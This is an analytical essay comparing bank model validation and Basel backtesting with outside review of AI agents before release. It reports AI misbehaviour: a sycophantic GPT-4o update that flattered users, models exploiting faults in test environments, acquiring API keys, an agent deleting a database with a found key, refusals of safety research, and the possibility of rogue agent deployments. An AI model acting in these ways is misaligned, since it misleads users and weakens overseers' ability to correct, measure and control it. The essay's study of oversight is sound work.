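The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that this growth would have been impossible without the new model. That slightly overstates the case, because the bank had already raised one limit when it became inconvenient and might have raised it again. Still, Bruno Iksil, the trader who ran the portfolio, wrote in March that the need to reduce value-at-risk had earlier kept him from taking as much risk as he wanted. Dimon told Congress that the new model had let the traders take more risk and had contributed to the losses.

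### Which part of the review failed

Effective challenge depends on expertise, independence and standing. The reviewers' expertise was adequate but not impressive. They recognised the danger of the manual process and quickly found mathematical problems, but they missed the division error, and there is no sign that they asked why the figures fell so far. A more expert group, however, would have lacked the same data and had the same single week for the review.

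The group was also formally independent. Its members did not work for the traders, and JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) describes it as independent. The risk staff inside the Chief Investment Office were supposed to be part of the second line of defence, but they were much less independent. One of them had co-written the model and was pressing for its approval. The task force found that some of these risk managers did not feel independent enough to ask hard questions. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, told the subcommittee that he described the risks but did not challenge trading decisions.

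The clearest failure was in the reviewers' standing. They attached conditions to the model, but people could use it without meeting them. An official at the OCC, the bank's main supervisor, later said the reviewers should have held firm when the pressure rose. The task force found some evidence that the pressure sped up the review and made the group more willing to overlook flaws. There is no record that the reviewers tried to refuse and were overruled. They may have had the formal power to refuse and decided that using it wasn't worth the trouble. For a developer designing a release process, that would be a worse problem than reviewers being overruled, because giving validators a veto would not fix it.

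A deadline for each condition would have helped, with approval lapsing if the deadline passed. Keeping the old model by default until someone explained the difference would also have helped.

### What the guidance could and could not do

SR 11-7 already called for restricting a model this flawed, and JPMorgan could have restricted it without stopping all trading. It could have run the new model alongside the old one, or applied the lower limit of $70 million while Hagan automated the spreadsheets.

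The guidance did not ensure close supervision either. JPMorgan sent the OCC copies of internal emails about the proposed change, but the OCC asked no questions. Banks needed the OCC's approval for models that determined their required capital, but not for value-at-risk models they used only to manage their own risk. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, in a report quoted by beSpacific, found that the New York Fed had identified risks in the office's trading as early as 2008 and planned examinations, but had not discussed those risks with the OCC as it should have.

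A written standard was more useful after the bank had lost $6.2 billion. In November 2012 the OCC called the bank's management of its value-at-risk models unsafe and unsound. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) reports consent orders with the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and new recommendations from a committee of the board. The committee recommended more systematic reports to directors on model approvals and clearer expectations about the "capabilities, stature, and independence" of risk staff. Those three qualities are very close to what the bank had already been advised to look for in SR 11-7 in 2011, before the losses.

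A willing bank can follow guidance, and a supervisor can cite it in later criticism. But guidance does little to restrain a manager in a hurry unless some response is automatic or someone outside is watching. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended investigating any model change that substantially lowers measured risk. An AI developer could adopt that rule with little effort. If a new version of its automated behavioural audit found half as many unauthorised deletions as the old one, the developer would run both versions on the same agent and hold the release until it could explain the difference.

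### Do banks understate risk when it pays?

One rushed model is little evidence about banks in general, but Kwak gives a reason to expect similar errors elsewhere. If Hagan's error had doubled the measured risk, the traders would have hit their limit at once and demanded an explanation. An error that halves the measured risk lets them trade more, so nobody complains. Even if honest modellers make mistakes equally in both directions, the mistakes that understate risk will go uncorrected for longer. Kwak gives no data, but economists have since tested the wider claim in three different ways.

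*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) uses German loan records to compare two groups of loans. For one group, banks calculated required capital with their own default models, as Basel II allowed, while the other was still under the older, fixed requirements. Both groups existed at once because banks moved their loan portfolios to the models at different times. The banks' estimated default probabilities were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the default rates that followed. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the models, even though their estimated risk was lower. This suggests that the lenders knew these loans were riskier than estimated, and had not just failed to predict a bad year.

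*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) avoids the problem of hindsight because it compares banks' estimates with each other, without needing to know who defaulted. It uses syndicated loans, in which several US banks lend to the same company together, so their estimates of that company's chance of default should be similar. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates, and the difference could reach a full percentage point across a portfolio. A bank short of capital gains most from a low estimate, so this is what one would expect if incentives were biasing the estimates.

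*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) is the closest study to the JPMorgan case and covers value-at-risk at large banks in North America and Europe. After a bank's equity capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its own forecasts more often in the following quarter. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading operations and when the financial system was under high stress, which is when supervisors most need the forecasts.

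Together, these three studies make a good case that banks understate modelled risk when they benefit from doing so, though they do not show how much of this is deliberate. They measure estimates from models that banks, and often supervisors, had already reviewed, so validation evidently did not remove the bias. Validation may still have reduced it, but none of the studies tests this by comparing validated models with similar unvalidated ones.

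JPMorgan kept changing its model after the scandal. A version introduced in the third quarter of 2012 lowered the office's average value-at-risk by $17 million. By April 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth model for these positions since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013). Banks have to update models, and the April change may have been as routine as JPMorgan said, but an outsider can't easily tell.

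AI developers have a similar but cruder incentive. A lower default estimate lets a bank hold slightly less capital against each loan, but a developer may not be able to launch at all unless its measured rate of misbehaviour is low enough. Reviewers would look for bias in the choices that affect whether an agent meets that threshold, such as which test runs to discard as faulty or when to stop looking for failures.

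### Errors that validators catch quietly

The public record consists mostly of validation failures, so anyone who judged the practice by that record would underrate it, perhaps badly. Senators do not investigate models that validators sent back, and banks have no reason to announce that they almost used a bad formula.

The reply is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. Banks and supervisors generally keep validation findings confidential, and the three studies above don't supply the missing evidence. The records of changed models that SR 11-7 suggested could help settle the question, especially if they showed whether each error overstated or understated risk. By Kwak's argument, traders will find many of the errors that overstate risk themselves, so validators contribute mainly by finding those that understate it.

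The JPMorgan documents contain one good example of modellers outside the office defending their results. A central group at the bank used a different measure to estimate the most the same portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress, at 99 per cent confidence. The estimate rose from about $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion in late February. Weiland told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked like "garbage". The group's head, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, replied that the model had not changed and that the latest increase came from $33 billion of new positions.

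The eventual loss was very close to the worst-case estimate of $6.3 billion, though this was partly luck, because a worst-case estimate is not a forecast. More importantly, people outside the trading office had a model the traders did not control, and they defended it when the traders objected. The subcommittee thought that acting on the estimate in early March could still have prevented the very large trades later that month. The head of the office accepted the figure only when it was too late. Even the central group made a concession at the end of March, when it let Hagan choose how to divide the existing positions between two risk measures to reduce the capital the bank had to hold.

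## Who reviews AI agents before release, and what power they have

JPMorgan's 2012 value-at-risk model passed independent review, which is a good reason to ask what reviewers can do with their findings, as well as whether a review took place. AI model reviewers generally know the technology well, but their independence varies widely, and almost nobody outside the developer can delay a release.

### OpenAI's testers and the GPT-4o update

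On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The review that missed this unintended behaviour had much in common with the testing of agents, although GPT-4o was chatting rather than acting through tools.

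OpenAI had run automated tests of maths, coding, personality and other areas. Experienced staff had talked to the model at length, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests had mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users to compare reactions. The automated tests looked good, but some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the model because the trial users liked it.

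A bank validator might have questioned whether that approval was good evidence. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also counted thumbs-ups, and a model trained to earn them will tend to do well on such a test, just as a credit score tends to look accurate on the loans used to develop it.

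The testers had the expertise to notice something that no metric recorded. They were less independent, since OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers, which puts them closer to a bank's first line of defence than its second. Their main weakness was their lack of authority. A bad result on a misuse test could block a launch, but OpenAI had mostly used its hallucination and deception tests to track progress, and a tester's impression had no formal weight. In OpenAI's defence, the objection was vague. A validator who told a bank's committee, without evidence, that a credit score felt wrong would have little influence either. But the committee could at least postpone its decision while someone found out what the validator had noticed.

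Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. It added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early testing phase with volunteers, and promised to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as big ones. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not say that a tester could stop a launch, or who would decide when the testers and the metrics disagreed.

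Seventeen months later, the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, as the new policy called for, after internal tests found deceptive and unauthorised actions. This is only one case, and probably an easier one, because test results are harder to dismiss than a feeling.

### What METR saw

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, publishes unusually detailed accounts of its reviews. Its funding comes from donors, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but the companies give it a significant amount of free access to their models. Considering only money, METR is more independent of the companies it reviews than a bank's validators are of the bank that employs them.

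METR's first review of a developer's risk report began on 20 August 2025 and lasted about ten weeks. The report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not negligible. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts and an internal critique. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions, such as whether anyone had trained the model to hide a capability, and got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed only one interview before publishing.

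Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to leave things out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. SR 11-7 called for banks to record changes like these.

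The review of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was faster, with a first draft after two weeks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the model was very low but not negligible, but criticised some of the evidence. For example, Anthropic had relied on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the model was not close to working autonomously as a researcher. In the version METR read, none thought better tools could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers when Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. A bank validator would object in the same way to a developer who rechecked only the unfavourable results.

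METR also conceded that it was more confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is a form of outcomes analysis that a reviewer working before release could not have used.

An appendix to the review lists misaligned behaviour by Opus 4.6, including a tendency to acquire API keys, the codes that give software access to other services. METR noted that the tendency had no clear source. The following month, an agent running on a Claude Opus model deleted PocketOS's database with a key it had found. METR was asking whether the model might contribute to a catastrophe, and a tendency to acquire keys is weak evidence of that, so it would be unfair to say METR missed a warning. A reviewer looking for ordinary unintended effects would have given the tendency much more prominence.

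METR (2026) did test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR treated cheating, meaning runs in which the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow:

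- 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours
- 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

METR decided that none of these was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in capabilities and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Its independent conclusion therefore rested partly on the developer's own results, as often happens when a bank validates a vendor's product. METR tested what the model could do much more than what it tended to do. It added that a reviewer could not tell from a conventional pre-release test whether future training had made bad behaviour rarer or only harder to detect. The reviewer would need deep access to the developer's internal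 systems to find out.

Two other projects provided more of that access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company shared its most capable internal model and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down. It planned to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to product launches. This may be the better schedule for fast-moving companies, since agents can do harm inside a company long before its customers get them.

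In the autumn, METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but disagreed about an early warning threshold, which it found the models had plausibly already crossed. Readers can't easily check this disagreement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the same risk report, needed no redactions, but it was based on that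 report alone and describes itself as "relatively lightweight".

### Independence without standing

METR's independence depends on the terms of publication at least as much as on its funding. These terms improved over time, though unevenly.

| Review | When | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text and made no changes |
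| METR on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | Anthropic could veto it; METR reworded one minor point |
| METR on four companies' internal agents | Assessment window 16 February to 16 March 2026 | No approval of the public report; each company could redact its own information or leave silently |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Published 26 June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text; METR changed no conclusions |
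| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment | Published 20 October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact; it did neither |
| METR on automated research | Published 5 November 2026 | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |

These accounts show no sign that a company suppressed an unwelcome conclusion, but METR's need for the companies' goodwill is a subtler problem. In a footnote to the four-company report, METR says that working relationships influenced both the option to leave silently and its fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. A bank supervisor would also drop a claim it couldn't defend, but it wouldn't have to worry that the bank might withdraw from supervision.

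None of these reviews gave METR power over a release. Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6 were already public when METR reviewed them. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Reviewers without a veto can still prompt changes, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But the flaw SecureBio found was easy to demonstrate, and OpenAI could fix it within three weeks. When a reviewer says that a developer's evidence is too weak, as METR did about Opus 4.6, the problem takes longer to fix and the reviewer has less leverage.

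### Testing by governments and by a competitor

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are taxpayer-funded government bodies. Both worked with developers in 2025 under voluntary arrangements, and neither could order OpenAI to delay a release. In a September 2025 account, OpenAI said it had given the UK institute non-public versions of its safeguards and models with some protections removed. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in defences against biological misuse. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that could operate websites for its user, and then tested the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day.

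The UK institute also tested Claude models, and its results show why government testing can help even without a veto. Earlier models had sometimes refused to take part in AI safety research, most noticeably in the institute's tests. Anthropic reported a significant improvement in Opus 4.6, but METR, another outside reviewer, wanted to know the reason for the improvement before giving the result much weight. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic privately supplied some of the explanation.

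Competitors have also reviewed each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in many respects, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more errors. Few reviewers could be more expert, and a competitor has no commercial reason to overlook a flaw. But both companies took part voluntarily, presumably at their own expense, and the models had already been released.

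### Proposals for a supervisor

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should treat AI developers more like banks. He defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview employees at any level and sit in on meetings. The law would give them power over developers by forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision.

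At first, supervisors would mostly learn and spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Because they would have access to the company's internal work, they could also examine agents that it uses but never releases. With these powers, METR's reviewers would not have needed Anthropic's permission to interview its employees, and no company could have left the four-company project halfway through.

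In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US securities brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency oversees it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that developers would initially share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. By contrast, nearly every US firm that sells securities to the public has to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. Until membership is compulsory, the AI watchdog would have more money than METR but about as much power over developers.

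The idea spread quickly. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described growing support for it but questioned whether it was any good. Three days after Hassabis's announcement, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a stronger body, a federal agency comparable to the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day.

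METR proposes that outside assessors periodically review how all AI developers use AI internally, with clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public. A company could redact parts of the published text but would have no general veto over it. These changes would make reviewers more independent, but the developer would still decide whether to release an agent.

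Members of Congress have proposed three major bills or drafts that go further, though none was law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much like the resident examiners at large banks. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

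The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. This provision comes closest of any in these proposals to addressing the PocketOS problem, in which the customer bore the loss, though the final wording would determine whether a customer counts as a third party. The leaders whose plans Axios compares are mainly worried about catastrophic and strategic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Wills would have supervisors focus on the most serious risks. That priority is defensible for a small agency, but the agency might never review an agent that deletes a startup's files.

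### Capture, scarce experts and delay

Wills takes seriously the risk of regulatory capture, in which supervisors may become too deferential to an industry that knows more than they do and can offer them much higher salaries. The risk looks greater for the body Hassabis proposes, because the companies would fund it. Wills's answer is to design the institution and hire its staff carefully, which is fair but not very specific. METR's footnote suggests one remedy, a legal right to information. METR's reviewers became more accommodating because they relied on voluntary access, even though no company paid them, so a legal right should remove part of the pressure.

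Supervisors don't always use their legal powers. The OCC, for example, asked no questions when it learned of JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model. Supervisors also approved many of the bank models that later studies found to be biased in the banks' favour. Supervision may still have helped, since nobody knows how the same banks would have behaved without it, but both examples are reasons not to expect much from legal powers alone.

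Good reviewers are also scarce. Wills admits that governments are often unwilling to match industry salaries, but argues that they can offer public service and real authority over decisions. This may attract some people, and a non-profit can apparently compete for funding, since METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. But METR completed only one employee interview in its first ten-week review, which suggests that time and access can limit a review before skill does. The scarcity of reviewers is a good reason to start with the few companies that train the most capable models, as Wills suggests.

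Developers are likely to object most strongly to delay. About ten weeks separated Anthropic's versions 5.1 and 5.2, and a 30-day review would take up a little over 40 per cent of such an interval if it began only when the developer had finished its own work. The delay would be shorter if reviewers started earlier on unfinished versions, as SecureBio did, or if they examined the company's testing process once and then looked only at what had changed. Banks do something similar when they require new validation only after a material change. Wills would also reserve formal intervention for serious concerns, so most releases would not be delayed.

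When supervisors have discretion, a developer may not know in advance what will satisfy them, and two supervisors may judge the same result differently. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and a government could do the same with legal force. Wills replies that fixed rules would soon be out of date and might hold back useful products. As a compromise, the developer could propose its own thresholds before testing, and the supervisor could hold it to them. Banks already set the acceptable range for a model's errors in roughly this way.

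Anyone who holds developers' secrets becomes a target for attackers, which Wills lists among the drawbacks of supervision. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An agency holding several companies' unreleased models would attract more determined attackers, and Wills wants strong information security from the start. Supervisors could reduce the risk by doing the most sensitive work on the developers' own premises.

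### Can AI do some of the validating?

If experts are scarce, AI systems could do some of their work, and developers already use them this way. Anthropic had a language model scan its training environments for incentives to seek power. When METR asked about the scan, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to run on 4 per cent of the environments, which staff had then given a basic manual check. METR recommended that such reviews use several different language models, ideally with people verifying their judgements, because one model might miss something important and copies of the same model would probably miss it too.

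Banks are also considering using AI agents as validators, which raises the same concerns. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) identifies an error that would make these agents look better than they are. When a bank introduces an agent, it usually also digitises its records and automates its routine tests. If validation then improves, a comparison with the old manual process attributes all of the improvement to the agent. The paper proposes building the automated workflow without a language model first, then crediting an agent only for the faults that this workflow misses.

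To test the scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei made six versions of an invented credit score and planted five faults in them. The automated workflow found three. In one version, the live formula used a weight of +0.7 where the specification had −0.4, so an applicant who should have scored 536 got 561 and passed the cutoff of 550. Running 40 chosen inputs through both formulas exposed this immediately. The other two faults take more interpretation. In one, the developer wrote that the score's predictions were acceptably accurate, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults when the score predicted 20.

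The study tested five scripted sets of responses rather than AI agents, and four of the scripts were deliberately bad. One only repeats what the automated workflow has already reported, one asks for more evidence about everything, one reports harmless differences as faults, and one accepts whatever the developer has written. Under simple scoring, all four get four of the six versions right and find three of the five faults, so they look identical and moderately useful. Under the stricter rules, none of them finds anything new, and their errors are counted. The script that asks for more evidence makes 12 unnecessary requests, the one that reports harmless differences raises 9 of a possible 14 false alarms, and the one that accepts the developer's account endorses all three of the developer's false statements.

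A bank should worry most about the credulous validator, because a validator that believes the developer provides no challenge. But the same person wrote the scripts and the scoring rules, so the result shows that the rules can tell these faults apart, not that real agents have them. Earlier versions of the scoring software also passed all of their own checks, as many as 62, while containing nine defects that could make a bad validator look good. The author found the defects in AI-assisted reviews. This is mildly encouraging about AI as a reviewer, but nobody knows how many the author would have found without it, which is the problem the study is about.

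An agent also has to save enough time to justify its cost. With a fixed cost C spread over N validations, an extra running cost c for each one and staff at r per hour, it must save more than

h* = (C/N + c) / r

hours per validation. If the fixed cost is $100,000, the running cost $100 and staff time $150 an hour, the agent has to save about 67 hours on each of 10 validations, or 14 hours on each of 50. The time that people spend checking its work comes off the savings. A large bank with hundreds of similar models could plausibly meet that target. An AI developer that releases a few very different agents a year might not, unless it counted every new version as a validation.

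Reliability is hard to establish with few test cases. If an agent makes no serious error in n independent cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that its serious error rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is about 22 per cent for 12 cases, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299. Ahmadi Achachlouei plans a pilot with 12 groups of test cases, which could show whether the method is workable but not whether an agent is safe to rely on. In the proposed design, the agent may suggest findings and tests but may not rate the severity of findings, approve a model or close an issue. Even a very good agent would therefore add expertise, while people would keep the authority to stop a release.

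An AI developer could use the same method by training a model to misbehave in a known way and seeing whether an AI validator notices. Anthropic has tried something similar, and its human and AI auditors found the planted behaviour. METR was not surprised, because the behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, and thought the result revealed little about subtler or rarer problems. A harder trial would involve behaviour closer to the PocketOS deletion, such as using a stray access key once in several thousand tasks.

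## Backtesting under the Basel rules, and what it can show about rare harms

An agent that misuses a stray access key once in several thousand tasks will probably pass a test of a few hundred tasks. Banks have a similar problem with rare trading losses. Since the late 1990s they have checked their value-at-risk forecasts with a standard backtest that catches large errors, often misses moderate ones, and is no use for the rarest losses. The same arithmetic limits what an AI developer can learn from clean test runs before release. Once the agent is in use, though, the developer can build a record far faster than a bank.

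### The traffic-light test

In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, allowed banks to use their own value-at-risk models to calculate the capital they needed for trading losses. A bank could reduce its requirement by reporting low figures, so the Committee penalised figures that proved too low. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) required banks to count their exceptions every quarter over the latest 250 or so trading days. An exception is a day on which the loss exceeds the model's one-day forecast at 99 per cent, so an accurate model produces 2.5 on average over that period. The capital requirement was normally three times value-at-risk, and the multiplier rose with the number of exceptions.

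| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | Nothing |
| Yellow | 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 |

A bank whose value-at-risk for this purpose was $100 million therefore needed $300 million of capital in the green zone and $400 million in the red zone. In the yellow zone, the bank had to hold extra capital unless it could show that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was automatic, with an exception only for extraordinary market upheavals.

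If each day is independent of the others, the probability that an accurate model has exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. This gives 8.1 per cent for no exceptions and 89.2 per cent for four or fewer. An accurate model therefore has five or more exceptions, and leaves the green zone, in 10.8 per cent of years. It reaches the red zone about three times in 10,000.

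The opposite mistake, passing an inaccurate model, is more common. Suppose a bank's 99 per cent value-at-risk figure really covers only 98 per cent of days. The bank should expect five exceptions a year, but 43.9 per cent of the time it will have four or fewer and stay in the green zone. If daily results follow a bell curve, that figure is about 12 per cent too low. With 97 per cent coverage, the figure would be about 19 per cent too low, and the bank would still stay in the green zone 12.8 per cent of the time.

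Backtesting easily detects much bigger errors. A value-at-risk half its proper size, which is roughly what JPMorgan's faulty formula may have produced, would lead to exceptions on about 12 per cent of days, or 31 a year.

The Committee used three zones because it knew that no single cut-off would both pass accurate models and catch inaccurate ones. It still preferred an imperfect test with known consequences to judgement alone. AI developers could copy this today by setting the consequences of each test result in advance, a step Mowshowitz found missing at Anthropic.

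A bank also has to record a cause for each exception. The Committee's suggested causes range from bad luck to basic faults in the calculation. Its example of a basic fault is a computer that divides by 250 instead of 225, the same kind of error that JPMorgan's spreadsheet contained sixteen years later.

The outcomes need checking as well as the forecasts. Trading results include fees, which can hide a loss the model failed to predict, so the Committee urged banks to repeat the backtest with the results they would have had if their positions had stayed the same overnight. Similarly, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that when a person approves each of an agent's actions, a clean record may only show that the person rejected the bad ones. A company that wants to remove the reviewer needs to know how often the agent would fail without one, which this record doesn't measure.

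### UBS in 2007

UBS, the Swiss bank, reported 16 exceptions at 99 per cent for the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. A quarter has about 64 trading days, so an accurate model would produce fewer than one exception on average. If the days were independent, the chance of such a model producing 16 or more would be about 3 in a billion billion.

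Credit Suisse reported seven exceptions at the same level, after two in the first half of the year. US investment banks used an easier 95 per cent standard, under which an accurate model has about three exceptions a quarter. Bear Stearns reported ten, Goldman Sachs five and Lehman Brothers three, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. Merrill Lynch conceded that its value-at-risk had "significantly underestimated actual losses".

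Lehman's count of backtesting exceptions was ordinary, and the bank failed a year later. Value-at-risk covers market moves over a day, and a bank can run out of money for many other reasons, so a good backtest was not evidence that Lehman was safe.

From the start of 1999 to the middle of 2007, UBS had about 2,100 trading days without an exception. An accurate 99 per cent model would have had about 21 exceptions over that period, and the chance of it having none is less than one in a billion. Either the forecasts were much too high or other income was hiding the losses. In both cases forecasts and outcomes did not match, but UBS stayed in the green zone throughout because the Basel test only penalises too many exceptions.

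The backtest gave no useful warning either. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, then UBS's supervisor, investigated whether the bank had recognised the extent of its exposure to subprime mortgages only in August 2007, according to the commission's *UBS Subprime Report* (2008). August was in the middle of the quarter with the 16 exceptions. UBS reported $18.7 billion of subprime write-downs for 2007 and announced another $19 billion of write-downs for the first quarter of 2008, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

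The Committee had foreseen part of this in 1996. Models estimate volatility from past markets, so when markets change abruptly, a bank can have many exceptions in a few weeks, all with the same cause. The binomial formula wrongly treats these exceptions as independent. This excuses some of UBS's exceptions, but the bank still took the losses.

### What the later rules changed

The Basel Committee carried the 1996 test over into an annex of Basel II, its next set of capital rules. Its 2019 market risk standard, written after the financial crisis, bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases. Unlike value-at-risk, this measure reflects the size of extreme losses. But an average of extreme losses is awkward to check by counting, so the backtest still uses the 99 per cent value-at-risk, the 250 days and the three zones. The multiplier now starts at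 1.5 and can rise to 2.

The 2019 standard also tests each trading desk, which is the more useful change for AI developers. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at 99 per cent in a year, or more than 30 at 97.5 per cent, must use the Committee's standard formula in place of the bank's model. Desk-level testing prevents a large desk with few exceptions from masking a bad one.

A developer's test results can hide a bad category in the same way. If an agent completes a million test runs without harm but has permission to delete anything in only 50,000 of them, the developer has only 50,000 runs of evidence about deletion.

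### Losses too rare to backtest

Some capital rules concern much rarer losses. For defaults on traded bonds, banks estimate the loss that they should have only a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding in a year. If the estimate is accurate, a bank should expect one exception every thousand years. It would need 2,500 years of results to expect 2.5 exceptions, as in the ordinary backtest.

Ten years without an exception would be very weak evidence that the probability of exceeding the estimate is as low as 0.1 per cent a year. If the true probability were 26 per cent a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of ten years without an exception, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Ruling out anything above 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take nearly 3,000 years without an exception.

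If supervisors pooled the records of a hundred banks over thirty years, they would have 3,000 bank-years but perhaps only three or four independent bad periods, because the same recessions hit all hundred banks. For losses this rare, a bank can check the parts of its model, such as yearly default rates, but has to take the final number largely on trust.

### A million clean runs

An AI developer testing for rare harm is in a better position than the bank, because it can run an agent a million times without waiting for a million days to pass. Suppose it sees no harm in n independent runs. The highest harm rate p that is still consistent with this result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

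(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

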